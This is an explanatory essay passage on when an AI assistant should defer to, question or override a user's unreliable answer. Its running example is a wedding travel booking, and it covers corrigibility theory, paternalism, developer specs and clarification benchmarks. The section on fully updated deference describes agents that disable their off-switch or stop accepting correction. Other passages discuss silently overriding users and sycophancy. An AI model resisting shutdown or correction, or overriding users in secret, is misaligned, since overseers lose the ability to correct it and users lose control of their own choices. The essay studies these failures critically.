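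People may also be unable to compare two options. Benavoli and colleagues model someone who notices a difference only if it exceeds a certain size. If the robot defers and the difference is too small, she in effect answers "either", which they count as slightly worse than getting one of the options. A cautious robot defers only if the worse of the two results, after this penalty, still beats acting alone. A more permissive robot defers if the better result does. If the robot knows her tastes exactly and the difference is too small for her to notice, deferring is never best.

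Options can also be hard to compare because people care about several things and have no fixed way to trade them off. One hotel may be cheaper and another closer to the church. Benavoli and colleagues' results still hold when one option is better in every respect, but otherwise their theory leaves the robot undecided. They expect such a robot to defer more often, because several preferences are harder to estimate than one. That seems right for the hotel if she hasn't settled how to weigh price against distance.

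### What happens when the agent has learned all it can

In all these models, the agent defers because the human knows something it doesn't. *Problem of Fully Updated Deference*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the objection that the agent will have no further reason to defer once it has learned what the human knows.

In the worked case, if the robot could find out for itself whether the action was good, it would act only when it was, for an expected value of 6 units. Deferring to someone with an error rate of e is worth 6 − 10e, so unless she never makes mistakes, the robot does better by learning first and then deciding alone. A robot that foresees this has a reason to avoid being switched off in the meantime. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn, and then decide.

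This can be harmful when the robot's way of learning leads it to the wrong goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI has a reason to listen to people because it is unsure about the colour. Once they say "red", it has no more questions, and nothing they do will persuade it that they never wanted paperclips.

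The article considers several possible solutions but leaves the problem open. Designers could make the agent believe that it can't learn the right goal by watching people. But the agent defers only because it expects people to act on the right goal, and if they do, watching them is informative. Designers could instead give the agent a kind of uncertainty that no evidence can resolve, but it would then average over the possibilities and behave as if it had a single fixed goal. They could also make the agent believe that its final conclusion will be wrong, but it's unclear why it wouldn't then correct that conclusion.

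Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replied to the objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky published on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that an agent becomes certain of a badly wrong goal only if its designers gave the right one zero probability. If they rule out the exact goal but allow one that differs by 0.1%, people should still get nearly everything they want. And an agent that isn't sure whether people would approve of an action, including waiting and watching, still has a reason to ask.

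Yudkowsky answered that the agent doesn't have to become certain. It stops learning once more evidence isn't worth gathering, and its average estimate at that point may be far from what people value. He accepted that a perfect rule for learning human values would produce an AI that nobody needed to correct, but argued that if the rule contained a mistake, the AI still wouldn't let anyone fix it.

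They disagree mainly about whether an agent could end up with a wrong model that no evidence can correct. Today's simpler systems clearly can. The robot arm described earlier could not represent the goal of keeping a cup away from someone's body, and Milli and colleagues' robot did worse than an obedient one when features were missing. Neither result shows that a far more capable AI would make such a mistake, but an agent's uncertainty among the possibilities it considers doesn't protect it from errors caused by the ones it leaves out.

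### Stop commands that do not depend on the agent's estimate

Carey shows how a single programming error can make a robot stop deferring to a human. In one game, an action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, while a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, the robot's program has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so the robot expects the action to be worth 2 or 54. Both figures are higher than the value of the alternative or of shutting down, so the robot takes the action whatever the human says. In half of those cases, or 5% overall, she loses 50 units. Her average loss from the error is therefore 2.5 units, which is more than she can gain from all the other cases.

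The earlier theorems don't apply here because they assume the robot draws the right conclusions from what it sees. This robot treats her command as evidence about a quantity it has defined wrongly, so no amount of evidence helps.

In a version where the robot must obey a shutdown command, she can order the safe alternative and shut the robot down if it ignores her, which gives her an expected payoff of 0.9 units. This protection fails if the robot can reach its goal by a route where she can't give the command. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because it then shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would otherwise expect to earn, the result depends on whether avoiding the command leaves the robot slightly worse or better off.

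Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the program is faulty. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead builds deference into the agent's goals. The agent has five separate objectives in strict order of priority, with deference first and the task last, so that no gain on the task can justify resisting a human. Nayebi proves that such an agent accepts correction in a single round of the partially observable game, and extends the guarantees to several rounds.

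An assistant could follow a similar rule for the word "stop", with ordinary software that blocks all purchases until the user lifts the block. "Sunday the 13th" is harder because it is an instruction to act. If the assistant always obeyed, it would also carry out her slips, and here doing nothing could make her miss the wedding too.

A less drastic remedy is to give deliberate corrections more weight. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a robot helping someone build one of two block shapes. For the first shape, the next block has to go at the side. For the second, it can go at the side or on top. A robot that takes moves at face value assumes that someone building the second shape picks each place half the time, so it treats a block at the side as only twice as likely if the person wants the first shape as if they want the second. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure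 of the second shape, it will build that one whatever the person does next.

A robot that reads moves as signals instead concludes that a block at the side must mean the first shape, because someone who wanted the second could have put the block on top and avoided any doubt. The travel assistant can reason the same way about a "Sunday" in reply to the read-back, because the user had the Friday option in front of her. But the assistant should allow for the chance that she didn't read the message.

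### When the estimated error rate is wrong

The thresholds above assume a known error rate, but the agent has only an estimate. Uncertainty about the rate doesn't affect a one-off decision in the worked case, because only the average rate matters. For that decision, someone whose error rate is equally likely to be 10% or 50% is as good a judge as someone whose rate is 30%. A wrong average matters only if it puts the agent on the wrong side of the threshold. The table again uses payoffs of +10 and −10.

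| Agent's confidence in its plan | Estimated error rate | True error rate | What the agent does | Expected payoff | Payoff of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 5% | Defers | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 60% | 20% | 35% | Defers | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 20% | 50% | Defers | 1 | 2 |
| 95% | 2% | 10% | Defers | 8.5 | 9 |
| 95% | 10% | 2% | Acts | 9 | 9.3 |

When the agent is unsure, say at 60% confidence, it can therefore misjudge the error rate by a wide margin and still be right to defer. The case for overriding when it is nearly sure is much less reliable, because it depends on distinguishing an error rate of 2% from one of 10%, which takes more answers than an assistant usually has.

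The loss in the last row is small only because the human rarely objects. When she does, the agent estimates a 68% chance that its plan is right, but the true chance is 28%. By going ahead, it loses an average of 4.4 units compared with stopping.

The agent's confidence in its plan can be wrong too, often for the same reason. If it has misjudged her goal, some of the answers it recorded as mistakes were correct, so it overestimates both her error rate and its own accuracy. Suppose that if its model is right, its plan is right 95% of the time and she errs 10% of the time, so it should act on its plan. If its model is wrong, its plan is right only 30% of the time and she errs 2% of the time. A 7% chance that the model is wrong is then enough to make deferring the better choice.

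Milli and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this kind of error, since it guarantees an advantage over obedience only to a robot whose model is correct. For the wedding, however, the assistant should book Sunday if she chooses it, even if users get the read-back wrong 15% of the time instead of 5%, because that is still below the 16% threshold.

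## When acting against an answer is justified

Suppose users get the read-back wrong 20% of the time instead of 5%. That is above the 16% threshold, so an agent that only compared expected losses would book Friday whatever the user replied. If she replied "Sunday", it would estimate a 79% chance that she meant it and still book Friday, because it counts a missed ceremony as five times as bad as a wasted ticket.

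Many people would object to this even if they accepted the figures, because an expected-value calculation doesn't establish who has the right to choose between the outcomes. She has seen the date of the ceremony and made a decision about her own weekend, and the losses of 100 and 20 are only the assistant's guess at how much each result matters to her.

### The unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill discussed a similar problem in *On Liberty* (1859), in which a man is about to cross a bridge that an onlooker knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill argues that the onlooker may forcibly stop him without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires, and "he does not desire to fall into the river". If the bridge is only risky, the onlooker should warn him and then let him cross, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk.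 Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to think properly.

The wedding case only partly resembles Mill's bridge. A user who arrives on Sunday will certainly miss a Saturday ceremony. But Mill could assume that the man didn't want to fall, while the assistant thinks there is a 49% chance that the user really wants to arrive on Sunday. The assistant also usually has time to warn her.

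The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good. Soft paternalism stops a choice only if it is substantially involuntary, for example because the person is misinformed or confused. It also allows delaying a choice long enough to find out whether it is voluntary. Hard paternalism overrules an informed and voluntary choice because somebody else thinks it is bad for the person. Feinberg accepted only the soft kind.

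If the user misread the question or has the wrong date in mind, she hasn't chosen to miss the ceremony, so stopping the Sunday booking is soft paternalism. If she means to miss it because she has quarrelled with her sister, booking Friday instead is hard paternalism. The assistant can't tell which it would be doing. A short delay to ask her is easier to defend, because Feinberg's principle allows it when there is reasonable doubt about whether she chose to miss the ceremony.

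Now suppose she knows the ceremony is at noon on Saturday and wants the cheapest flight, which lands at 10:30 that morning. The assistant warns her that this flight arrives more than an hour late about one day in five. She replies that she has seen the warning and wants the flight anyway. This may be imprudent, but she is informed, and she may need the money or dread an extra night with her family. Buying her a Friday ticket would be hard paternalism, so the assistant should book the flight she asked for.

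Feinberg also thought that a choice should have to be more clearly voluntary when the possible harm is greater or harder to undo. An assistant can accept a user's hasty answer about a seat, but it should check that she understands an answer that would make her miss a wedding. Critics worry that this standard allows hard paternalism in practice, because an agent that dislikes a choice can always decide that the person didn't understand it well enough. One safeguard is for the agent to decide in advance what would count as an informed answer, such as a reply to a message that gives both dates, and then accept that reply whatever the person chooses.

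Some philosophers defend hard paternalism. Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that people predictably choose badly even by the standard of their own goals, and that this can justify measures such as a ban on cigarettes. But governments can base such laws on evidence about millions of people and debate them in public, while a travel assistant has only a calendar entry and a couple of answers to go on.

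### When a person's choices conflict

Soft paternalism assumes there is something the person would choose if she were informed and paying attention. The experiments on preference reversal cast doubt on this for smaller matters, where people give different answers to equivalent questions. Welfare economists, who study how to judge whether people are better or worse off, have the same problem because they usually treat a person's choices as evidence of what is good for her.

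In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) rank option A above option B only if the person never picks B when A is available, however the choice is presented. If the person picks A in some settings and B in others, Bernheim and Rangel leave the options unranked.

The resulting ranking can't be circular, even if the person's choices are. If it put A above B, B above C and C above A, the person could never pick any of them when offered all three, but they have to pick something.

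The traveller who chose a direct flight at £120 extra also said that a direct flight was worth only £80 more to her. Suppose she would choose it at up to £150 extra. Her answers both favour the direct flight if it costs less than £80 extra, and the connecting flight if the direct one costs over £150 more. Between those figures they conflict, so an agent has no basis for calling either booking a mistake.

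Applied mechanically, the rule would also leave the wedding unranked, because the user asked for travel to the ceremony and then picked a day that would make her miss it. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an analyst to discard a choice if other evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options. In another paper, they mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that these visitors want to be hit by a car. An assistant can likewise discard "Sunday" if it has evidence that the user misread the question, but not just because the answer looks unwise.

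In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to a more ambitious approach. They argue that many behavioural economists treat a person as a consistent chooser trapped inside an error-prone mind, and try to work out what that inner chooser wants. Their example is a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. He may not have made an error; he may just feel more like eating whatever he sees first. Giving him perfect information, reasoning and self-control therefore doesn't settle which he would take.

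Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that correcting people's mistakes doesn't require an inner chooser. That seems right for factual mistakes. The assistant can conclude that a misread question produced the wrong booking if it knows that the user wants to be at the ceremony and didn't realise Sunday was too late. It doesn't need a complete and consistent ranking of everything she might do that weekend. The objection is much stronger for the £120 flight, where she knows all the facts and still gives conflicting answers. If the assistant overrode her there, it would be choosing between her answers by its own preference.

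### Robots that refuse commands

Robotics researchers have looked for ways for a machine to question an order without taking over the decision. In *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*, published in Scientific American, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz describe several orders that a robot should question. In one, a distracted owner tells a household robot to pour olive oil, thinking the robot is already at the salad on the dining table. The robot is still in the kitchen, and it pours the oil onto a hot stove. Like a user with the wrong wedding date, the owner has given a sensible order based on a false belief.

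Briggs and Scheutz programmed small humanoid robots to check five things before obeying an order: whether the robot knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do it now, whether the person has the authority to ask, and whether the action breaks a rule, such as one against dangerous actions (Ackerman, *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*).

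In one test, a person told a robot near the edge of a table to walk forward. The robot refused because there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the command, the robot said that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and the next time the robot heard the command, it walked off the edge into the person's arms.

The robot gave a reason for refusing, and Ackerman points out that this lets the person supply any missing information. Likewise, if the travel assistant explains that Sunday is the day after the ceremony, the user can reply that the wedding has moved or that she is only going to the party.

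Briggs and Scheutz call their robot credulous because it couldn't tell whether the person meant to catch it. The assistant can check some of what the user tells it, such as a new wedding date, but not whether she has quarrelled with her sister. However, the robot risked damage if the promise was false, while a wrong booking would mainly affect the user, so the assistant has more reason to take her word than the robot did to take the person's.

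Refusing a command can also change what people want done, even if it gives them no useful information. In another experiment, a robot built a tower of cans and told each participant that it was proud of its work. The participant's task was then to order it to knock down this tower and two others. When the robot obeyed at once, every participant had it knock down the tower. When it protested and eventually made a sobbing noise, 12 of 23 participants left the tower standing. An assistant that pleads with the user to reconsider might likewise change her mind without giving her a good reason, so it should tell her what will happen without pleading.

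Guide dogs provide another model. Their trainers teach them to ignore a command that would lead the handler into danger, such as stepping into traffic, and call this intelligent disobedience. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, divide it into five stages, which also fit the wedding:

1. Identify the general objectives, such as keeping the user safe and within her budget.
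2. Identify the objective of this task, which is to get her to the ceremony.
3. Recognise her plan, which is to arrive on Sunday.
4. Check whether the plan achieves the objective, which it doesn't.
5. Mediate between the command and the objective, for instance by explaining the conflict to her.

Mirsky and Stone contrast an intelligently disobedient robot, which acts only for its handler's purposes, with the broader idea of an AI "rebel agent", which may refuse an order for reasons of its own. They also argue that a robot that changes the route must be able to explain the change and make it acceptable to the handler.

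A guide dog can usually stop at the kerb without making anything worse, but a travel assistant that stops may lose its user the last seat. Mirsky and Stone's example of a powered wheelchair also involves more time pressure than the guide dog, because the chair should slow down on a congested road even while its driver keeps pressing the accelerator. The driver feels the chair slow immediately and can respond, whereas a traveller wouldn't immediately notice that an assistant had quietly changed a ticket.

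### Options short of overriding

If the user can't reply for a few hours, the assistant doesn't have to choose between Friday and Sunday straight away. It could buy a refundable Friday ticket, which preserves her chance of attending and which she can cancel if she really wants Sunday. Suppose that this ticket costs her 5 units more than an ordinary one, including any fee, that there is a 30% chance of the Friday seats selling out while the assistant waits, and that Sunday seats will remain available. Using the earlier losses of 100 and 20, the expected losses are

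Book Sunday now: 0.51 × 100 = 51

Wait without reserving anything: 0.51 × 0.3 × 100 ≈ 15

Book an ordinary Friday ticket now: 0.49 × 20 ≈ 10

Book a refundable Friday ticket now: 5

Buying the refundable ticket counts as holding, because the assistant can still undo it. But a hold is temporary, and if she doesn't reply before the cancellation deadline, she will have a Friday ticket that she may not want. The assistant should therefore tell her the deadline and what will happen if she doesn't answer. It also needs her permission to spend the money, even temporarily.

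For less important matters, the assistant can state its assumption and proceed. If she asked for a quiet hotel but then picked one above a bar, it could book that hotel and mention the bar in the confirmation. This saves her a question, but it works only if she reads the message and can still change the booking. The shoppers checked less carefully after answering clarifying questions, which is a reason not to rely on this approach for the wedding.

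Complying while warning suits the user who wants the risky Saturday morning flight. The assistant should warn her before it pays, while the warning can still affect her decision. Repeating the warning after she has acknowledged it would be nagging, and might wear her down in the same way as the robot's protests.

### What developers ask of their assistants

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced a new version on 29 October 2026, explains that models increasingly need to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to what people intend. One of the new version's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose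 and act for themselves.

In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI accepts that a model which follows only the letter of its instructions will fail people in situations they didn't anticipate. But it warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. So even if the travel assistant is confident that the user would pick Friday once she noticed the date, it should show her the date and let her pick.

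The new version also covers how to use background information about a user. As Mowshowitz summarises it, a model should draw on a user's history but not let it override the details of a request. On that reading, the calendar is a reason for the assistant to question "Sunday" but doesn't justify changing it.

The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) is more specific about mistakes. If a message contains contradictory information that suggests the user mistyped or misremembered something, the assistant should lean towards asking before it does anything costly. Another rule is that later instructions replace earlier ones from the same person, which would favour "Sunday" over the original request. However, an instruction doesn't apply if the assistant suspects the instruction is mistaken, so the natural way to find out which rule fits is to ask the user.

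Under the same version, the assistant and the user should agree on what it may do, how much it may spend and when it must check with her. It must then stay within those limits even if exceeding them seems to be in her best interest. In OpenAI's example of a business trip, the assistant proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline before booking anything. It should also prefer steps it can reverse itself to steps the user would have to reverse. OpenAI added these rules for agents in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that the newest version lets users explicitly override the rule on limiting side effects, which they formally couldn't do before.

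Anthropic gives similar advice with more emphasis on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that the company's model, Claude, should consider both a user's immediate desires and their final goals. For example, when Claude fixes one bug in a program, it should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. If it disagrees with how the user wants a bug fixed, it can say so but should fix it the user's way. It should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants.

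In the wedding case, both companies' approaches lead to much the same behaviour while the user can reply. The assistant should point out the conflict, ask her, and follow an informed answer. The case is harder if nobody can reach her and the last seats are selling. OpenAI told assistants in 2025 to minimise irreversible harm from a possible misunderstanding, which favours buying the Friday ticket. But the rule about staying within agreed limits seems to count against buying a ticket for a day she didn't choose. Mowshowitz complains that many examples in the 2026 version have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases like this.

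Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to fixed rules, but they favor rules where mistakes would be severe, where judgment may be unreliable, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. An agent's judgment about when to override its user may often be unreliable, because the agent seldom has enough of the user's answers to estimate how often they are wrong. This supports having a few firm rules about overriding, even in a system that otherwise relies on judgment.

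Models don't always follow such documents. *SpecEval* measured how often each developer's models kept to its own published rules, as judged by that developer's own models. The scores were 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The models and documents tested were older ones, and some low scores were due to badly worded rules. For example, the judges marked answers down for explaining how to perform CPR because OpenAI's rule about preventing imminent harm called for only generic advice.

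### A decision table

The table gives recommended responses to four kinds of conflict. The columns show whether the user can reply before the agent has to act and, if not, whether the agent can take a step it can later undo.

| Kind of conflict | She can reply in time | She can't, but a reversible step exists | She can't, and every option is final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable mistake, low stakes | Defer and mention the conflict | Defer | Defer |
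| Possible mistake, high stakes | Re-query | Hold | Override and tell her at once if wrongly following her would be far worse than wrongly overriding her; otherwise defer |
| Conflicting answers, no evident goal | Re-query once with the options side by side, then defer | Defer to her latest answer, reversibly | Defer to her latest answer |
| Informed choice that looks unwise | Warn once, then defer | Defer | Defer |

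**Low stakes.** Suppose a user who has always taken aisle seats asks for a window seat. If getting the right seat is worth 1 unit to her and answering a question is a burden of 1 unit, asking can't leave her better off. The assistant should book the window seat and mention that it differs from her usual choice. If she can't reply, the case for deferring is less obvious, because an assistant that is 80% sure she made a slip would gain her an average of 0.6 units by booking the aisle seat instead. But its confidence may be misplaced, and 0.6 units is a small gain for taking the decision away from her. This holds even if she can't change the seat later, though a mistake matters less if she can.

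When the stakes are high and the user can reply, reading her answer back to her takes a few seconds and may prevent a serious loss. If she can't reply but the assistant can reserve a refundable seat, reserving it protects her chance of attending and leaves the decision with her.

If she can't reply and every option is final, doing nothing may also make her miss the ceremony. This is the closest case to Mill's bridge, since there is no time to warn her. With losses of 100 and 20, booking Friday has the lower expected loss as long as the chance that she wants to be at the ceremony is above one in six:

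100q = 20 × (1 − q), so q = 1/6 ≈ 17%

The assistant's 51% estimate could be badly wrong and Friday would still be the better booking, because the argument depends much more on the difference between the two losses than on the assistant's confidence. If the losses were equal, a small error in the estimate could reverse the result, and the assistant should follow her answer.

Overriding her answer is also easier to defend here because her instructions conflict. She asked for travel to the wedding and then named a day that misses it. This defence doesn't hold if she confirmed Sunday after seeing the date of the ceremony. The assistant must also stay within the budget and permissions she has given it.

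Suppose that her answers conflict because she picks a hotel near the church but then says she would pay less for the better location than it adds to the price. Showing her both hotels with their full prices might help her decide, so one more question is reasonable. If she can't reply, the assistant should follow her latest answer, using a free-cancellation booking where one exists. She will expect it to do this, and no evident goal would justify doing anything else, even though her latest answer isn't necessarily truer than the earlier one.

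**Informed choices.** The user who accepted the risk of the Saturday morning flight should get that flight. Her decision still holds if the assistant can't reach her later, or if the ticket can't be refunded and she knew that. If the airline then moves the flight's arrival to 12:30, she is certain to be late, and she had agreed only to a risk of that. The flight is now a possible mistake with high stakes, so the assistant should contact her again. Requests that would endanger other people raise different questions, because paternalism concerns only a person's own good.

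### Why an agent should never override silently

When the assistant makes the one override in the table, it must tell the user at once. The most practical reason is that a secret change may not work. If the assistant books Friday without telling her, she will go to the airport on Sunday, after her flight has left and the ceremony is over.

Secrecy also removes the easiest way to find out that the assistant was wrong. A user who hears about the Friday booking straight away may be able to cancel it, sell the ticket or change her other plans. If she doesn't hear, she may never notice, just as the workers in Wu's experiment missed most of the swaps. An assistant that treats her silence as approval will become more confident in its judgment, whether or not it was right.

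Once she knows that the assistant sometimes changes her bookings without telling her, she has to check all of them, even the ones it made as instructed, which defeats much of the purpose of having an assistant.

The agent should tell her if it changes the day she travels. The best argument against disclosing every change is that constant notices about small corrections would teach people to ignore them, including the important ones. OpenAI raised a related problem in 2025, warning that too many requests for confirmation can train users to approve everything automatically. The agent can reduce this risk by making fewer changes and listing minor ones together in the confirmation.

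An agent might also stay silent about a change because it expects the user to reverse it if she finds out. But if she would reverse it even after hearing the agent's reasons, that is strong evidence that she meant her original answer. Keeping the change secret would then be hard paternalism, with the added wrong of deceiving her.

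## Testing how agents cope with unreliable answers

To test how agents handle an unreliable answer like "Sunday the 13th", a tester has to know what the user wants and hide it from the agent. A simulated user, usually a language model with a script, answers the agent's questions, and the tester controls the timing and type of the simulated user's mistakes. The score has to include the number of questions as well as the outcome, because an agent could avoid most errors by checking everything repeatedly.

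In the wedding example, the simulated user's hidden goal could be to attend the ceremony on Saturday. She says "Sunday the 13th", repeats it if the agent asks again in the same words, and corrects herself if the agent mentions the date of the ceremony. In a second version, the user has quarrelled with her sister, gives the same answer and means it. The test needs both versions because an agent that ignores surprising answers would get full marks if they were all mistakes, and an agent that obeys every answer would get full marks if none were.

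### Noticing that an answer is unreliable

ClarifyMT-Bench, by Luo and colleagues, covers the first step, noticing that something is wrong. It has 1,020 ambiguous requests, each continued with six types of simulated user. One gives the missing detail precisely and one refuses to give it. The other four reply vaguely, go off topic, contradict themselves or get a fact wrong. The model then either asks again or answers the request. Luo and colleagues generally treat answering as correct after a precise reply or a refusal, and asking again as correct after the other four types of reply.

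| Model | Precise | Contradictory | Factually wrong | Refusal | Average of all six types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70% | 89% | 89% | 39% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 92% | 94% | 36% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 97% | 84% | 15% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 82% | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 97% | 42% | 39% | 73% | 58% |

Much of the difference between these models is in how readily they ask. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always asked again after a contradiction, but also after about half of the precise replies. Qwen-2.5-7B tended not to ask again. A program that always asked would be right for four of the six types and average at least 67%, which is better than Qwen-2.5-7B and OpenAI's o3 (64%). All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

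The main score depends only on whether the model asks or answers, so repeating the question word for word scores the same as a careful read-back. Because the conversation is written in advance, the test can't show whether the question would have worked. Luo and colleagues also had another model rate the questions from 0 to 5, and its ratings correlated at 0.66 with people's.

Models also became less accurate as the conversation went on. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 78% of the time on the first turn and 56% on the third, mostly because it answered too early by the test's standard. That standard is debatable on the third turn, because someone who has already given two useless replies may give another, and an agent that expects this can be right to stop asking.

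To improve the scores, Luo and colleagues built ClarifyAgent, which splits the decision into steps and runs the same language model for each. One step labels every necessary detail as known, missing or conflicting. Another predicts which of the six types the user is. A planner then uses both results to decide whether to ask. With Qwen-2.5-7B, average accuracy rose from 58% to 88%. It rose from 42% to 92% for contradictory users and from 39% to 84% for factually wrong ones. For precise users, who now faced more needless questions, it fell from 97% to 85%.

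This looks partly circular, because ClarifyAgent guesses among the same six types that the benchmark uses, and the type largely determines the right action. Luo and colleagues tested the agent with one step removed at a time, and their results suggest that the guess explains only some of the gain. Average accuracy was 81.5% without the guess, compared with 82.1% without the step that extracts details and 83.0% without the planner. Removing the guess did lower accuracy to 72% for contradictory users. Real people are also harder to classify, since the same user can be precise about dates and vague about hotels.

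### Recovering from contradictions

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called RegretBench, made up of questions with several possible meanings. One example is a question about where Fort Amsterdam is, since more than one fort has that name. The simulated user has one meaning in mind, and the model can ask up to five clarifying questions in its own words before it commits to an answer.

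The model earns 1 point for identifying the right meaning. It loses points for the length of its messages and for things like asking an irrelevant question or failing to commit. Regret is the difference between the model's total and that of a reference strategy that uses the benchmark's list of meanings and useful questions directly. The scoring involves the same kind of trade-off that REVOIR makes before each question.

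Two models faced three kinds of user. The contradictory user gives conflicting information occasionally, not every time.

| Model | User | Right meaning | Average turns | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Cooperative | 71.1% | 1.07 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Vague | 67.1% | 1.98 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Contradictory | 67.1% | 2.33 | 0.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Cooperative | 77.5% | 1.63 | 0.56 |
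| Llama 4 Maverick | Vague | 77.4% | 2.03 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Contradictory | 76.9% | 2.47 | 0.49 |

Contradictions hardly changed how often the models succeeded but made the conversations much longer, as one would expect if the errors were mostly independent. Persistent errors would be a harder test.

The drop in reward overstates the damage done by contradictory users. Of the 0.165 points that Qwen 3.5 Flash lost with them, longer messages account for 0.090, wrong meanings for 0.040 and penalties for 0.035. Ta and colleagues also deduct points when the user's reply is contradictory, so part of the drop follows automatically from the choice of user. Another model, K2-Think V2, found the right meaning 74% of the time with cooperative users, but the deduction for length brought its average reward down to −4.2.

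Some successes are also lucky guesses. K2-V2, a related model that almost never asked anything, was right 39% of the time.

### Following a wrong answer

In the wedding case, a wrong answer can lead to a wrong purchase. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models as agents that operate websites, on 74 tasks such as booking a stay or sending a job offer. The agents received the tasks both in the original wording and as requests from simulated people with different ages, jobs and technical skills. The simulated person knew the full task and answered the agent's questions, while the agent saw only the conversation. On average, agents met 69% of the requirements with the original wording and 44% with the simulated people's requests.

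The agents asked 609 questions. Only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said. The simulated users were supposed to answer truthfully, but 78% of their answers added details that weren't in the task and 9% conflicted with it. Runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

That gap doesn't prove that the wrong answers caused the failures. Agents asked more often on tasks they also tended to fail with the original wording. A difficult or confusing task could make the agent ask, the simulated user answer wrongly and the run fail, even if the answer did no harm. The comparison is also based on only about 55 conflicting answers.

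One case does show how such an answer can cause a failure. An agent asked which year a request referred to, and four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, although the website had data only for 2024. All four runs failed. When the request had its original wording, the agent didn't ask and succeeded. The agent could have used the website's data to question the answer, as it could use the calendar in the wedding case.

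In a more direct experiment, Li and colleagues repeated every task with GPT-6 Astra but required it to ask at least one question before acting. For the simulated people's requests, the share of runs with a question rose from 38% to 100%, but the extra questions didn't improve the average score, which went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference small enough to be chance.

For the 36 tasks that involved taking an action, the score with the original wording fell from 0.583 to 0.472. These instructions were already complete, so the agent had nothing to gain by asking. Five tasks changed from success to failure and one from failure to success. In all five failures, the simulated user added a condition that wasn't in the task, such as the wrong year or a request to confirm by message before hiring someone. The agent followed the added condition and never submitted anything.

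This is better evidence of cause because only the requirement to ask changed. The result is still small, since six coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time. The five may not all have been mistakes, either. If a real user asked to confirm before hiring, the agent would be right to wait. The automatic check compares the outcome with the original task, so it can penalize an agent for following a new instruction. Li and colleagues found the same problem elsewhere. In 11% of the runs that scored lower than with the original wording, the agent had stopped because the user asked it to.

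Language models are known to give way to people who are mistaken, a weakness researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that AI assistants often abandoned correct factual answers when a user questioned them. The assistants they tested are long out of date. Giving way on facts also differs from the wedding case, because a model can know a fact better than its user does but seldom knows her wishes better.

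### Mistakes in the request itself

A user's first instruction may be wrong before the agent has asked anything. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that at least two of three ordinary models could solve, then introduced a fault into the instruction, such as an unclear goal, a false premise, a missing or wrong detail, or ambiguous wording. A user with a false premise might, for example, ask for travel to a Sunday wedding that is really on Saturday.

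In tasks involving operating systems and databases, false premises reduced scores by an average of 41% and faulty details by 50%. Asking questions helped on these tasks. DeepSeek-v3.2 solved 85% of the original tasks but only 57% when they contained a false premise, which rose to 67% when it could ask questions. With faulty details, asking raised its score from 46% to 69%.

In tasks that used online services, the option to ask made results worse, by about 25 points when the wording was ambiguous. Bao and colleagues give two reasons. After switching to conversation, agents sometimes broke the strict format the services required. They also mistook technical errors for unclear instructions and gave up. An agent can therefore ask a sensible question and still do worse because asking disrupts the rest of its work.

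They also measured whether agents asked before using a high-risk tool. When requests contained false premises or faulty details, agents went ahead without asking in over 70% of the tasks that involved such tools. The measure accepts any suitable type of question, whether or not the agent understood the reply. The simulated user knew the true goal and guided the agent towards it, so these results show how well agents recover from a faulty request when the later answers are good.

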